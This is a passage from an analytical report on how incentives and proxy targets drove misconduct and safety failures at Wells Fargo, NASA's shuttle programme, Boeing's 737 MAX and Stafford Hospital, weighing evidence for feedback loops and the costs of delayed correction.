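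Suppose that 9 in every 100 companies are committing fraud, whoever audits them. If ordinary scrutiny exposes 3 of the 9, and the extra scrutiny of Andersen's former clients exposes all 9, the normal detection rate is one in three. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated this same rate from real data, and it implies that about 10 per cent of large listed American companies commit securities fraud in an average year. They put the cost at about 1.6 per cent of companies' share value a year, according to the University of Toronto's *Two out of three corporate frauds go undetected, research finds*.

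The calculation rests on two main assumptions, one of which is that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud. If it exposed only 6 of the 9, the same division would give a detection rate of one in two, and the estimate would understate how much fraud stays hidden. Dyck and his colleagues therefore describe their result as a lower bound.

The other assumption is that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, which readers who remember Enron may doubt. If 12 in every 100 Andersen clients had been committing fraud and all 12 were detected, the calculation would give a detection rate of one in four when the true rate was one in three, and so would overstate the amount of hidden fraud.

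Estimates of corporate fraud have changed as the research developed. In 2013 the abstract of an earlier version of *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?* said that 14.5 per cent of companies engaged in fraud each year, and a 2014 draft by Dyck and colleagues put the detection rate at one in four. The estimates depend even more on how fraud is defined. Starling Insights' *How Common is Corporate Fraud?* (2023) reports the researchers' estimate that 41 per cent of companies materially misstate their accounts, a much broader category than securities fraud.

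Undetected cases may also develop differently from known ones. A false entry that stays the same size may never attract attention, and a company can sometimes remove it quietly in a good year, but one that doubles every two years eventually becomes too large to hide. If so, a list of exposed frauds will overstate how often false entries grow.

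## Wells Fargo: sales targets and unauthorised accounts

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, admitted in 2020 that it had opened millions of fraudulent or unauthorised accounts and other products between 2002 and 2016. Its employees opened them to meet sales targets. For much of that period, the bank counted the misconduct it caught, and these counts provide a rough record of how the problem changed.

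The admission is in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, under which prosecutors agreed not to charge the bank if it kept to certain terms. Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) is more detailed. The bank's independent directors commissioned it from a law firm, which interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. The two accounts overlap because the directors shared their findings with the prosecutors. The directors were also judging a bank they were responsible for overseeing. Bloxham (2017), in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, argued that they had failed to get at the root causes. The directors do admit some mistakes, such as not pushing harder to replace Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the bank's retail division, known as the Community Bank. Tolstedt declined to be interviewed for the investigation.

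### Cross-selling and the sales targets

Cross-selling means selling more products to customers a bank already has. Wells Fargo measured it as the average number of products per household in the Community Bank, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013. The bank published this ratio from at least 2000 until 2016. It told investors that the ratio's growth showed the strategy was working, and that it sold customers only what they needed. The pay of some executives, including Tolstedt, depended partly on the ratio.

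The ratio was a proxy for how useful customers found the bank, but staff could raise it without helping any customer. A debit card that a customer never used counted as one product and could stay in the ratio for up to four years.

Tolstedt and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, were responsible for the annual sales targets, which rose almost every year until a small reduction for 2013. People at the bank called them "50/50 plans" because leaders expected only half of the regions to meet them. Managers divided the targets among regions and branches, and daily reports ranked the districts. Every January, the "Jump into January" campaign raised the daily targets further. In Los Angeles, district managers in costumes formed two lines, and each branch manager had to run between them to a whiteboard and report the number of sales.

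In early 2012, a branch banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day earned a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 earned $800. After 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to sales, so staff who missed their targets risked a bad review. Many believed they could also lose their jobs, which were worth much more than the bonuses. Witnesses told the directors that staff were sometimes dismissed for missing targets, but the investigation did not establish how often.

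The law firm reviewed 1,341 files on employees who had left because of sales misconduct. Many blamed sales pressure and few mentioned bonuses. They had reason to shift the blame, and the files were not a random sample, but other evidence also suggested that pressure mattered more than pay. Fear of a bad review seems to have had most of the effect that bonuses have in Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model.

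Some employees forged signatures or opened accounts without telling the customer, and others signed up their relatives. One branch manager's family had 81 accounts, including 24 in her teenage daughter's name.

The bank tried to discourage worthless sales by tracking a second proxy, the share of new checking and savings accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. From 2010, district managers could lose some of their bonus if this funding rate fell below a set level, initially 85 per cent. This gave staff a reason to fake deposits, and some secretly moved money from a customer's existing account into the new one, a practice the bank called simulated funding.

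### Warnings from 2002 to 2012

In the summer of 2002, the bank's investigators found that almost all the staff at a Colorado branch had gamed a sales promotion, in some cases by issuing debit cards without customers' consent. The bank's insurance against employee dishonesty normally required it to dismiss everyone involved. That would have left the branch with hardly any tellers or bankers, so the bank obtained an exception from the insurer. The bank also set up a task force, which introduced ethics training, adjusted the bonus plans and looked for suspicious sales.

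Two years later, a manager in the investigations unit wrote a memo on gaming. Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. The manager concluded that staff felt unable to meet their targets honestly and cheated because they feared losing their jobs. Two other banks had dismissed significantly fewer people for gaming after they changed their sales incentives. The manager recommended that Wells Fargo consider reducing or abolishing individual targets and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them.

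The memo reached the chief auditor and personnel managers in the Community Bank, among others. But when the task force reported to Tolstedt that December, it left out the memo's findings. She already understood the risk. That year she had told a senior colleague that a bank paying its staff for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". In 2005 another investigations manager described the problem as "spiraling out of control".

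| Year | Employees who lost or left their jobs over sales misconduct |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 21 |
| 2004 | 223 (projected) |
| 2011 | 935 |
| 2012 | 1,142 |
| 2013 | about 1,000 |
| 2014 | 1,327 |
| 2015 | 960 |

These figures come from different internal reports, which may not have counted the same things. They also exaggerate the increase, because the bank was growing and merged with a large rival, Wachovia, at the start of 2009. To allow for this, the directors' consultants calculated the rate per employee. They found that allegations rose fivefold, from 288 in the second quarter of 2007 to 1,469 in the last quarter of 2013, while the rate per employee nearly tripled. Without the types of gaming least likely to affect customers, such as giving a colleague credit for a sale, the rate doubled between early 2008 and late 2013.

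Even the adjusted figures partly reflect how hard people were looking. The peak at the end of 2013 coincided with a large investigation in Los Angeles and the first newspaper reports, which probably both prompted extra complaints. The funding rate is a useful check because it does not depend on investigators. It fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012, although simulated funding would have inflated it. Together, the two measures are good evidence that the problem grew.

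By 2012 many managers were objecting openly. A team led by the division's personnel department recommended that Tolstedt's deputies stop raising the targets. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, took her concerns to the bank's chief risk officer, Michael Loughlin. Tolstedt told Stevens to stop talking to Loughlin and to "toe the line". Loughlin thought this was ridiculous, but he could not give the Community Bank orders.

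### Exposure, penalties and a limit on growth

The Los Angeles Times reported on the bank's sales practices in October and December 2013. In February 2014 the board was first told that they were a noteworthy risk. A year later, managers lowered their rating of that risk from high to medium. The Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank in May 2015. That month the bank's chief executive, John Stumpf, assured a colleague by email that the problem was "not systemic". A board committee also asked that month how many people the whole Community Bank had dismissed, and the presentation it received mentioned 230 dismissals.

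The directors learned the full number of dismissals, about 5,300 since 2011, when the bank settled with regulators and the city of Los Angeles in September 2016. The bank paid $185 million and abolished its sales targets from 1 October, just over 12 years after the memo that suggested this.

The first estimate of potentially unauthorised accounts was 2.1 million. About 27 per cent of these were credit cards and the rest were bank accounts, according to American Banker's *Credit cards draw regulators’ focus in review of unauthorized accounts*. A later review covering more years raised the estimate to as many as 3.5 million. Both figures are uncertain because the consultants identified suspicious accounts largely from patterns in the records, without confirming each one with the customer. They may have counted some accounts that customers wanted and missed some unwanted ones.

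In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its risk management. This asset cap, which was also a response to other abuses of customers, stayed in place until June 2025. In 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations into its sales practices. This included $500 million for investors it had harmed, according to a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss.

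### How one year's misconduct could lead to more

The clearest feedback loop came from how leaders set targets. They set each year's target above the previous year's sales and rarely subtracted the sales that staff had faked. The directors write that the problem "built on itself", because staff had to open even more worthless accounts to beat a total that already included such accounts. The bank admitted the same thing to the Department of Justice.

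In an example with invented figures, the number of products that customers want grows by 2 per cent a year. Each year's sales target is 10 per cent above the previous year's sales, and staff open enough unwanted accounts to meet it.

| Year | Wanted products | Unwanted accounts, if the target builds on all past sales | Unwanted accounts, if it builds only on wanted products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
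| 2 | 102 | 8 | 8 |
| 3 | 104 | 17 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 106.1 | 27 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 108.2 | 38.2 | 8.5 |

Both targets are too high, but only the first makes the misconduct compound. Under it, each unwanted account adds 1.1 accounts to the next year's target, so the carry-over factor is 1.1, the same as in the costly cover-up described earlier.

The real loop was probably weaker than this, because staff often missed their targets and, from 2012, the bank regularly lowered them partway through the year. The loop is well documented, but its strength is unknown because neither the directors nor the prosecutors calculated how much of each target was based on fake or unwanted sales.

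A second feedback loop would form if honest employees ranked low and left while successful cheats became managers. Parts of this are documented. Managers often promoted employees for their sales, and some of those promoted took bad practices with them. For example, one East Coast branch manager had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as an automatic part of an account. Tolstedt held up the head of the Arizona region as a model, although some of that region's managers encouraged staff to sell customers duplicate accounts.

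It is less certain that honest people left faster. The Community Bank lost at least 30 per cent of its staff in every twelve-month period between 2011 and 2015, but turnover was high at other financial companies too. In 2010, 33 per cent of the Community Bank's tellers left, compared with 28 per cent elsewhere. Wells Fargo later set up a programme to rehire former employees, including some who had left because of sales pressure. Nobody has compared the sales records of employees who left with those of employees who stayed, so this part of the loop is an inference.

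Leaders also took the dismissals as a sign that the system was working. When Stumpf learned in 2013 that the bank dismissed about 1 per cent of Community Bank staff each year for sales misconduct, he concluded that the other 99 per cent were doing their jobs properly. Raphaelson found a similar figure "mind boggling" because it was so low. The bank's auditors rated its controls effective that December, partly because the bank was finding and dismissing offenders.

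This reasoning overlooked everyone who had not been caught. More dismissals might not have changed leaders' minds, because leaders could take the dismissals as proof of good detection. The directors have emails and interviews showing that leaders thought this way, and this thinking plausibly delayed the end of the targets. There is no direct evidence that the reasoning led any employee to cheat.

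### Similar incentives at other banks

After the 2016 settlement, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, reviewed sales practices at more than 40 other large and midsize banks. The OCC's head, Joseph Otting, described the results to Congress in June 2018. Some of the banks reviewed gave employees credit for accounts that customers never used or that were funded with a transfer from another account at the same bank (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Both rules had made it easier for Wells Fargo employees to game their sales targets.

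But the OCC found possible problems with only about 20,000 of the more than 500 million accounts opened over three years. Otting said that fewer than half of those 20,000 were potentially unauthorised, which is less than 1 in 50,000 of all accounts opened. Wells Fargo's first estimate alone came to roughly half a million potentially unauthorised accounts a year.

The two figures are not directly comparable because Wells Fargo's consultants counted accounts that fitted a suspicious pattern, while the OCC described accounts where banks had no proof of the customer's consent. The OCC refused to name the banks or publish its detailed findings. American Banker's *Banks took wide-ranging actions to head off more sales abuses* reports that eight senators complained this left the public unable to rule out an industry-wide problem. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2018) noted that examiners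 had raised 252 matters for individual banks to address and five issues across the industry. In response to similar criticism, Otting said the OCC was tracking about 4,000 such matters at any given time.

Even if the OCC missed nine out of ten unauthorised accounts, the true total for more than 40 banks over three years would be below 100,000. This suggests that sales incentives of this general kind are not enough to produce a failure on Wells Fargo's scale, which a study of Wells Fargo alone would not show. However, the 2013 newspaper reports may have prompted other banks to tighten their rules before or during the period the OCC examined.

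Republican staff of the House Committee on Financial Services blamed Wells Fargo's structure, which gave division heads unusual freedom from central control. They wrote that the rest of the industry had moved away from this model. That would help explain why the correction came so late, but it may not have been the only difference. One person interviewed for American Banker's *Wells Fargo not alone* said that most other firms also kept their processes separate, with no way to pass problems upwards. A better comparison would cover how high other banks set their targets and what happened to staff who missed them, but the OCC has not released that information.

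### The four conditions and the cost of waiting

Wells Fargo easily meets the first condition, since targets, rankings and reviews all rewarded sales that customers did not need. The best evidence for the second, that the incentive changed behaviour, comes from the January campaign. In every year from 2008, the funding rate in January was below the average for the year, and staff often held back December sales so that they would count in January. The delays suggest that the campaign influenced staff, whereas the low funding rate alone could reflect customers' own reasons for leaving new accounts empty. Misconduct also rose as the targets became harder to meet, which is hard to reconcile with Stumpf's preferred explanation that a few dishonest employees were responsible.

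The third condition is growth through feedback, and the evidence for it is good but incomplete. Misconduct grew faster than the workforce, and leaders based new targets on past sales that included fake ones, which would have made misconduct grow. But by about 2010 many customers already had the products the bank wanted to sell, and new regulation had made some accounts less profitable. Rising targets in this weaker market would have caused more cheating even if leaders had removed every fake sale from the baseline. Separating the two effects would require recalculating each year's targets without the fake sales.

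The loop also weakened before the bank abolished its sales targets, so partial correction worked to some extent. After the bank began easing the targets in 2013 and monitored sales more closely, allegations fell to 958 in the first quarter of 2016. A pause in some of the monitoring during the winter of 2013–14 may explain part of the early decline, but the funding rate also recovered to more than 95 per cent by 2016.

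On the fourth condition, the costs managers could see at first were very small. In 2013 the bank's lawyers reported that all the employment cases over sales misconduct in the previous 18 months had settled for less than $1 million. Three years later the bank paid $185 million in penalties, and the publicity led to falls in its share price that cut its market value by about $7.8 billion. The $3 billion settlement followed in 2020. The asset cap also limited the bank's growth for more than seven years, and the resulting loss is hard to estimate.

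Most of this increase came after the misconduct had started to decline, so it is not evidence that the misconduct was compounding. Some of it came from concealment, because hiding facts from investors was another offence the authorities could punish. In 2015 the bank told the US stock market regulator that its ratio counted products "used" by customers, although executives knew that many of them were not. The bank also hid from investors that 0.04 of the ratio's 0.11 rise in 2013 came from adding a new type of product to the calculation, and the rest from accounts that had been inactive for at least a year.

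The bank would have lost some sales if it had corrected the incentive earlier, and Tolstedt was reportedly "scared to death" of losing them. The fake sales were worth very little. The directors' consultants calculated that removing the empty and potentially unauthorised accounts they had identified would have lowered the cross-sell ratio by at most 0.04 in any quarter, or less than 1 per cent. That calculation leaves out honest sales that employees might not have made without the pressure, and nobody has published an estimate of those. But if the bank had abolished its targets in 2004 and lost $250 million in profit every year until 2016, it would have lost $3 billion in total, about the same as the 2020 settlement alone.

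## NASA and Boeing: schedule pressure and safety margins

Wells Fargo could count the cases of misconduct it caught, but safety margins are harder to monitor because a flight that comes close to disaster can look much like any other. Investigators had to use engineering records to reconstruct how the margins shrank before the space shuttles *Challenger* and *Columbia* were lost and two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed.

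### Damage to *Challenger*'s seals

*Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The presidential Rogers Commission traced the accident to a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel cases, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The designers relied on putty to keep hot gas away from the rings and expected no damage to the rubber.

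Cost influenced the design from the start. Four companies bid for the contract in 1973. NASA's evaluators ranked Thiokol fourth on design and development, but the agency chose the company because its bid was the cheapest and its technical faults seemed easy to correct.

In 1977 a test showed that pressure opened the joint slightly when it should have closed it, which loosened the rings. That October Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". He also drafted two memos, which his branch chief signed and sent in 1978 and 1979. The first warned of "catastrophic failure". The Commission found no reply to either. The shuttle first flew in April 1981 with thicker shims and larger rings but the same basic joint.

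| Flight | Damage | Reason for continuing to fly |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd, November 1981 | Gas ate 0.053 inches into a ring about 0.28 inches thick | None recorded; nobody raised it at the next flight's review |
| 10th, February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Thiokol calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a test |
| 15th, January 1985 | Gas got past the first ring in two of the joints between cases and heated a second ring | The exposure was brief and the second ring would act as a backup |
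| 17th, April 1985 | A first ring in a nozzle joint lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the second ring eroded too | Managers blamed a weak leak test and proposed a stronger one |

Managers first expected no O-ring erosion, then accepted it within a calculated limit, and then relied on the second O-ring when gas got past the first. But NASA had formally stopped treating the second O-ring as a dependable backup in December 1982, because the joint could open too far for it to seal. Marshall and Thiokol managers continued to say that it was a dependable backup in most circumstances.

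Erosion on the 17th flight was nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the calculation had assumed the first ring would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, suggested to him that if the analysis was wrong for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the joints between cases was suspect too.

Mulloy responded to that damage by placing a formal constraint on future launches, then waived it for six consecutive flights. In December 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Brian Russell, asked for the erosion problem to be closed, although work on a solution continued. When Rogers asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed five days before *Challenger*'s last launch. Mulloy said the entry was an error.

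### A leak test that made the damage worse

Before each flight, technicians pumped air between the two rings to check that they sealed. The putty could hide a leak, so NASA raised the air pressure in stages. But the air blew holes in the putty, and hot gas could later pass through them and hit a ring as a concentrated jet.

The Presidential Commission calculated that damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12 per cent of flights at the lowest test pressure to 56 per cent at the middle pressure and 88 per cent at the highest. For the joints between cases, the Commission wrote that more than half of flights had damage after the pressure increase, but its list of flights shows damage on 6 out of 15, compared with 1 of the first 9 flights. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol said they had known that higher pressure could cause more holes.

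In the clearest physical feedback in the *Challenger* record, damage led to a higher-pressure test, which probably caused more damage. But the loop could not run for long, because the test pressure never went above 200 pounds per square inch. The type of joint that failed in 1986 had been tested at that pressure since early 1984. NASA had also switched to a different putty in 1983, shortly before the damage became common, and the change may explain part of the increase.

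### The burden of proof on the eve of launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight gas had leaked past two primary rings. Cold rubber is stiffer and slower to fill a gap. In a Thiokol bench test, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

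In a teleconference that evening, Thiokol's engineers told NASA that the shuttle should not fly below 53°F. According to the Presidential Commission, Mulloy challenged their reasoning, and George Hardy, another senior Marshall manager, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. One of them, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later, Thiokol recommended launching.

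Lund testified that contractors normally had to convince Marshall they were ready to fly. That night, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and the contractor could not. Roger Boisjoly, the engineer who argued hardest for a delay, gave a similar account.

The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is uncertain. Suppose an engineer thinks a launch has a 1 in 10 chance of disaster but cannot prove it. A manager who requires proof of safety will stop the launch, while one who requires proof of danger will let it go ahead, and would do so even if the engineer's estimate were 1 in 3.

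The data looked inconclusive that night, partly because the participants compared only flights with damage to the joints between cases. One of these flights was at 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol had included the undamaged flights in the comparison. When the Commission did, it found joint damage on only 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below.

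Officials above Marshall knew nothing of the argument. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known about the 53°F limit. The Presidential Commission also learned that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference.

### Schedule pressure or honest belief

NASA had promised that the shuttle would make space travel routine and economical, which required frequent flights. The Presidential Commission found that the nine flights in 1985 had already strained the agency's staff and equipment, yet it had scheduled 15 for 1986 and planned to reach 24 a year by 1990. Many contract workers were working 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the Challenger accident, tired staff contributed to a dangerous loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before another shuttle's planned launch.

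The flight rate was a proxy measure that counted launches but gave little indication of whether each one was safe. The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that Marshall's remarks had influenced him much. Commercial pressure could also favour caution. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers that NASA might give the contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not fix the seals soon.

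According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew or should have known about the hazard. In its view, they failed to prevent a predictable accident because they neither acted promptly nor told senior officials.

Vaughan blamed mistake rather than misconduct and argued that nobody had knowingly broken a rule. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* notes that she called the poor flow of information between layers of NASA "structural secrecy", which does not require anyone to hide anything deliberately.

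The record supports much of this. Mulloy had the authority to waive the launch constraint he had imposed, and no launch rule set a minimum temperature for the joints. After the accident, he still maintained that the dispute with Thiokol was for his level of management to settle. But NASA's rules required managers to report launch constraints to the level above, and the Commission found no mention of this one in any flight review document. Somebody therefore broke the reporting rule, although the evidence does not show that they did so knowingly.

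The two accounts are compatible if schedule pressure influenced how much evidence people thought they needed. The strongest explanation that does not involve incentives is technical misunderstanding, since neither organisation fully understood how the joint sealed. That explains the early mistakes well, but it explains less well why managers settled each new doubt in favour of flying.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, compared the decisions to Russian roulette, where the odds are the same on every turn. The risk to each flight may not have grown, but managers clearly tolerated more damage over time, and each safe return made it harder for the next objection to succeed. On the evening before the launch, Mulloy could point to 24 successful flights under the existing launch rules. The *Challenger* accident therefore combined an early design fault with a feedback loop that made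 people less willing to correct it.

A 1992 White House advisory committee put the cost of recovery at $12 billion, including a replacement shuttle. Correction took almost 11 years, from Ray's report in October 1977 to the first flight with redesigned boosters in September 1988. Nobody has published what a redesign would have cost in 1977, but some booster cases were still awaiting final machining then, and there was no shuttle fleet to ground.

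### What had returned by the time of *Columbia*

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its way back to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven crew members. Two people later died searching for debris. Insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank during launch and damaged the shuttle's left wing. Foam had struck shuttles on earlier flights, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that NASA had tolerated these strikes "without sufficient engineering justification".

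The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) says that three practices from before *Challenger* had returned: too little concern about unexpected behaviour, a silent safety programme and schedule pressure. But the same passage says that NASA's culture and many of its practices had "remained intact" after 1986. This leaves unclear whether the reforms after *Challenger* worked for a while and then lost their effect, or never changed these practices.

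The Rogers Commission recommended a central safety office with direct authority over safety throughout NASA, but NASA only partly carried this out. It created the office without that authority, and each space flight centre kept its own safety staff, who reported to the centre's director.

Schedule pressure fell, then returned from a new source. In August 1986 President Reagan took NASA out of the business of launching private satellites, and NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* described several actions that had reduced the demand for shuttle flights. By the late 1990s, however, the agency needed the shuttle to build and supply the International Space Station, and a delay to one launch held up the next stage of construction. Before *Columbia*'s last flight, managers were working towards a fixed date for delivering Node 2, a part of the station.

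The shuttle programme's budget also lost 40 per cent of its purchasing power over about a decade, and NASA cut staff and handed some safety oversight to contractors. Scarce resources are the strongest alternative to an explanation based on incentives. But the board also blamed NASA for keeping its ambitious plans when it could not get the budget for them, so the shortage was partly a result of NASA's own choices.

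The evidence for a feedback loop is weaker for *Columbia* than for *Challenger*. Uneventful flights probably made foam strikes seem less serious, but the budget cuts and the station deadline largely had other causes. Two accidents, the first after 24 successful flights and the second after 87 more, are too few to show whether the average risk had changed.

The board's findings are also not independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory, because she wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The facts about budgets, safety staff and deadlines, however, do not depend on her interpretation.

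NASA's redesign of the booster joint lasted much better than its limits on schedule pressure. The joint never caused another accident, but the limits depended on later leaders continuing to accept fewer flights. After losing *Columbia*, NASA did not fly the shuttle again until July 2005, and it never replaced the orbiter.

### The value of avoiding simulator training

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in August 2011, eight months after its rival Airbus launched a more fuel-efficient version of the A320. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move their existing 737 pilots to the new model after a short computer course, without flight simulator sessions, which cost money and take pilots off the schedule.

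In a September 2020 report, the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. Southwest's first firm order was for 150 aircraft, so the discount would have totalled $150 million on that order alone.

The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. In 2013 Boeing staff noted that describing MCAS as a new function could lead to more demanding certification and training. They preferred to present it as an extension of an existing system.

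The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees at a time, and only if the aircraft was both at a steep angle to the airflow and under high acceleration. In 2016 engineers extended MCAS to low speeds, where they raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the acceleration condition. A fault in a single sensor measuring the angle of the airflow could now trigger the system. MCAS could also act repeatedly, and two full activations would take the stabiliser close to its limit.

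That year Boeing asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA officials responsible for training agreed without knowing how much more powerful MCAS had become.

### Certification by Boeing's own staff

American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees, who act for the regulator while the company pays them. The FAA has too few specialists to check every part of a new airliner, and company engineers often know the design best. The arrangement also puts those employees under pressure from both the regulator and their employer. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the committee obtained, 39 per cent of them said they had experienced undue pressure.

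The committee found that some of these representatives knew about important problems that did not reach the FAA. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds, but in a 2012 simulator session a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but the design still relied on one sensor.

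On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor activated MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed into the Java Sea and killed 189 people. That December the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019 after another sensor failure, killing 157 people.

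Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator. Boeing's direct costs were an estimated $20 billion or so. Avoiding the training had been worth far less to Boeing, even if other airlines had received the same discount as Southwest.

Error is the strongest alternative explanation. Boeing's engineers thought pilots would treat an MCAS fault like a familiar stabiliser problem and switch the motor off. Knowledge of the 2016 changes to MCAS was also scattered within the company. In 2022 a jury acquitted a former Boeing pilot accused of deceiving the FAA about those changes. Indonesian investigators found maintenance and crew errors as well as design faults in the Lion Air crash.

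Error does not explain the 2013 discussion about how to describe MCAS, in which staff considered the effect on training. The incentive clearly influenced the description they chose, but no document shows that anyone chose a single sensor to avoid giving the $1 million discount.

The MAX looks more like an early commitment with delayed effects than a feedback loop, since nothing suggests that one weakness in MCAS caused the next. However, correction became more expensive even while the software stayed the same. Every aircraft sold with the promise of minimal training made it more expensive for Boeing to admit that pilots needed more, and every delivery exposed more passengers to the fault in MCAS.

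### The door plug and Boeing's partial recovery

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel covering an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died, and eight people had minor injuries. Boeing workers had opened the plug at the factory so that others could repair nearby rivets, and the aircraft left the factory without the four bolts that should have held the plug in place.

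The following month, an expert panel reported on Boeing's safety culture. Congress had ordered the review after the MAX crashes, and the panel had started work well before the blowout. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety, and confusion about how to report problems. Boeing had reorganised its delegated certification staff to protect them from interference, but the panel thought retaliation was still possible.

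In June 2025 the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that Boeing had not given its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Staff were supposed to record the removal of any part so that it would be inspected after they put it back, but nobody did this for the door plug. Boeing's audits and the FAA had documented problems with this process for at least ten years. The NTSB also faulted the FAA for not making sure Boeing dealt with these problems.

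Ten years of similar violations are evidence that the problem persisted, but not that it grew. Earlier failures may have contributed to later ones through the loss of experienced workers. The MAX grounding and the pandemic disrupted production, many experienced workers left, and Boeing then hired new workers while trying to increase production. Only one of the 24 people on the factory's door team had opened a door plug before, and he was away when his colleagues opened this one. Inexperience is also the best explanation that does not depend on incentives, though managers decided how fast to build with an inexperienced team.

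After the blowout, the FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for safety violations around the time of the accident. It alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with authority delegated by the FAA to approve a 737 MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. Later that month the FAA nevertheless allowed Boeing to resume issuing final safety certificates for some aircraft, alternating weeks with FAA inspectors. In October it raised the limit to 42 a month.

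In November 2025, a federal judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing over the MAX crashes at the Justice Department's request. In return, Boeing had agreed to pay or invest about $1.1 billion, including an additional $445 million for the victims' families and $455 million for its safety and compliance programmes.

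## Mid Staffordshire and the Post Office: targets, reputation and denial in public bodies

Boeing's shareholders bore much of the cost of its mistakes, and its customers could order from Airbus instead. Managers of public bodies rarely face either threat, but they can still pursue status or protect a reputation in ways that harm the people they serve. In the mid-2000s the managers of Stafford Hospital, in the English Midlands, cut nursing posts while they sought a higher status for it from the government. The Post Office, which the British government owns, defended faulty accounting software for about twenty years while courts convicted people using evidence from it.

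### Savings and promotion at Stafford Hospital

The Mid Staffordshire trust, the public body that ran the hospital, wanted to become a foundation trust. This status gave successful hospitals more freedom to borrow, keep surpluses and make decisions without the Department of Health. Applicants had to show healthy finances and meet national targets, such as dealing with almost all emergency patients within four hours. Basic nursing care was much less visible because the regulator relied largely on each hospital's own declaration that it met the standards.

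For 2006–07 the trust's managers set out to save £10 million, about 8 per cent of turnover, and cut more than 150 posts. In 2008 a review found the trust was short of about 120 nurses. Assuming £35,000 a year for each nurse, filling the gap would have cost £4.2 million a year, or 42 per cent of the planned savings.

The Healthcare Commission, which then regulated hospital quality, described the results in 2009. Receptionists with no clinical training judged how urgently patients arriving at the emergency department needed help. Doctors left seriously ill patients to treat people with minor complaints who were about to pass the four-hour limit. On the wards, some patients went without food or water or lay in soiled sheets, and relatives came in to wash and feed them.

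Robert Francis, a barrister, led one inquiry into this care, which reported in 2010, and then a public inquiry into why the authorities had missed it. The second inquiry drew on more than 250 witnesses and over a million pages of documents (Francis, *Robert Francis QC's statement on publication of the Public Inquiry Report*, 2013). He concluded that the trust had sacrificed acceptable care in pursuit of its targets, financial balance and foundation status. A government summary on wired-gov described a system that had "put corporate self interest and cost control ahead of patients". Francis sharply criticised the trust's board but did not blame any single person or organisation (ITV, *Key recommendations of NHS Mid Staffordshire public inquiry*, 2013).

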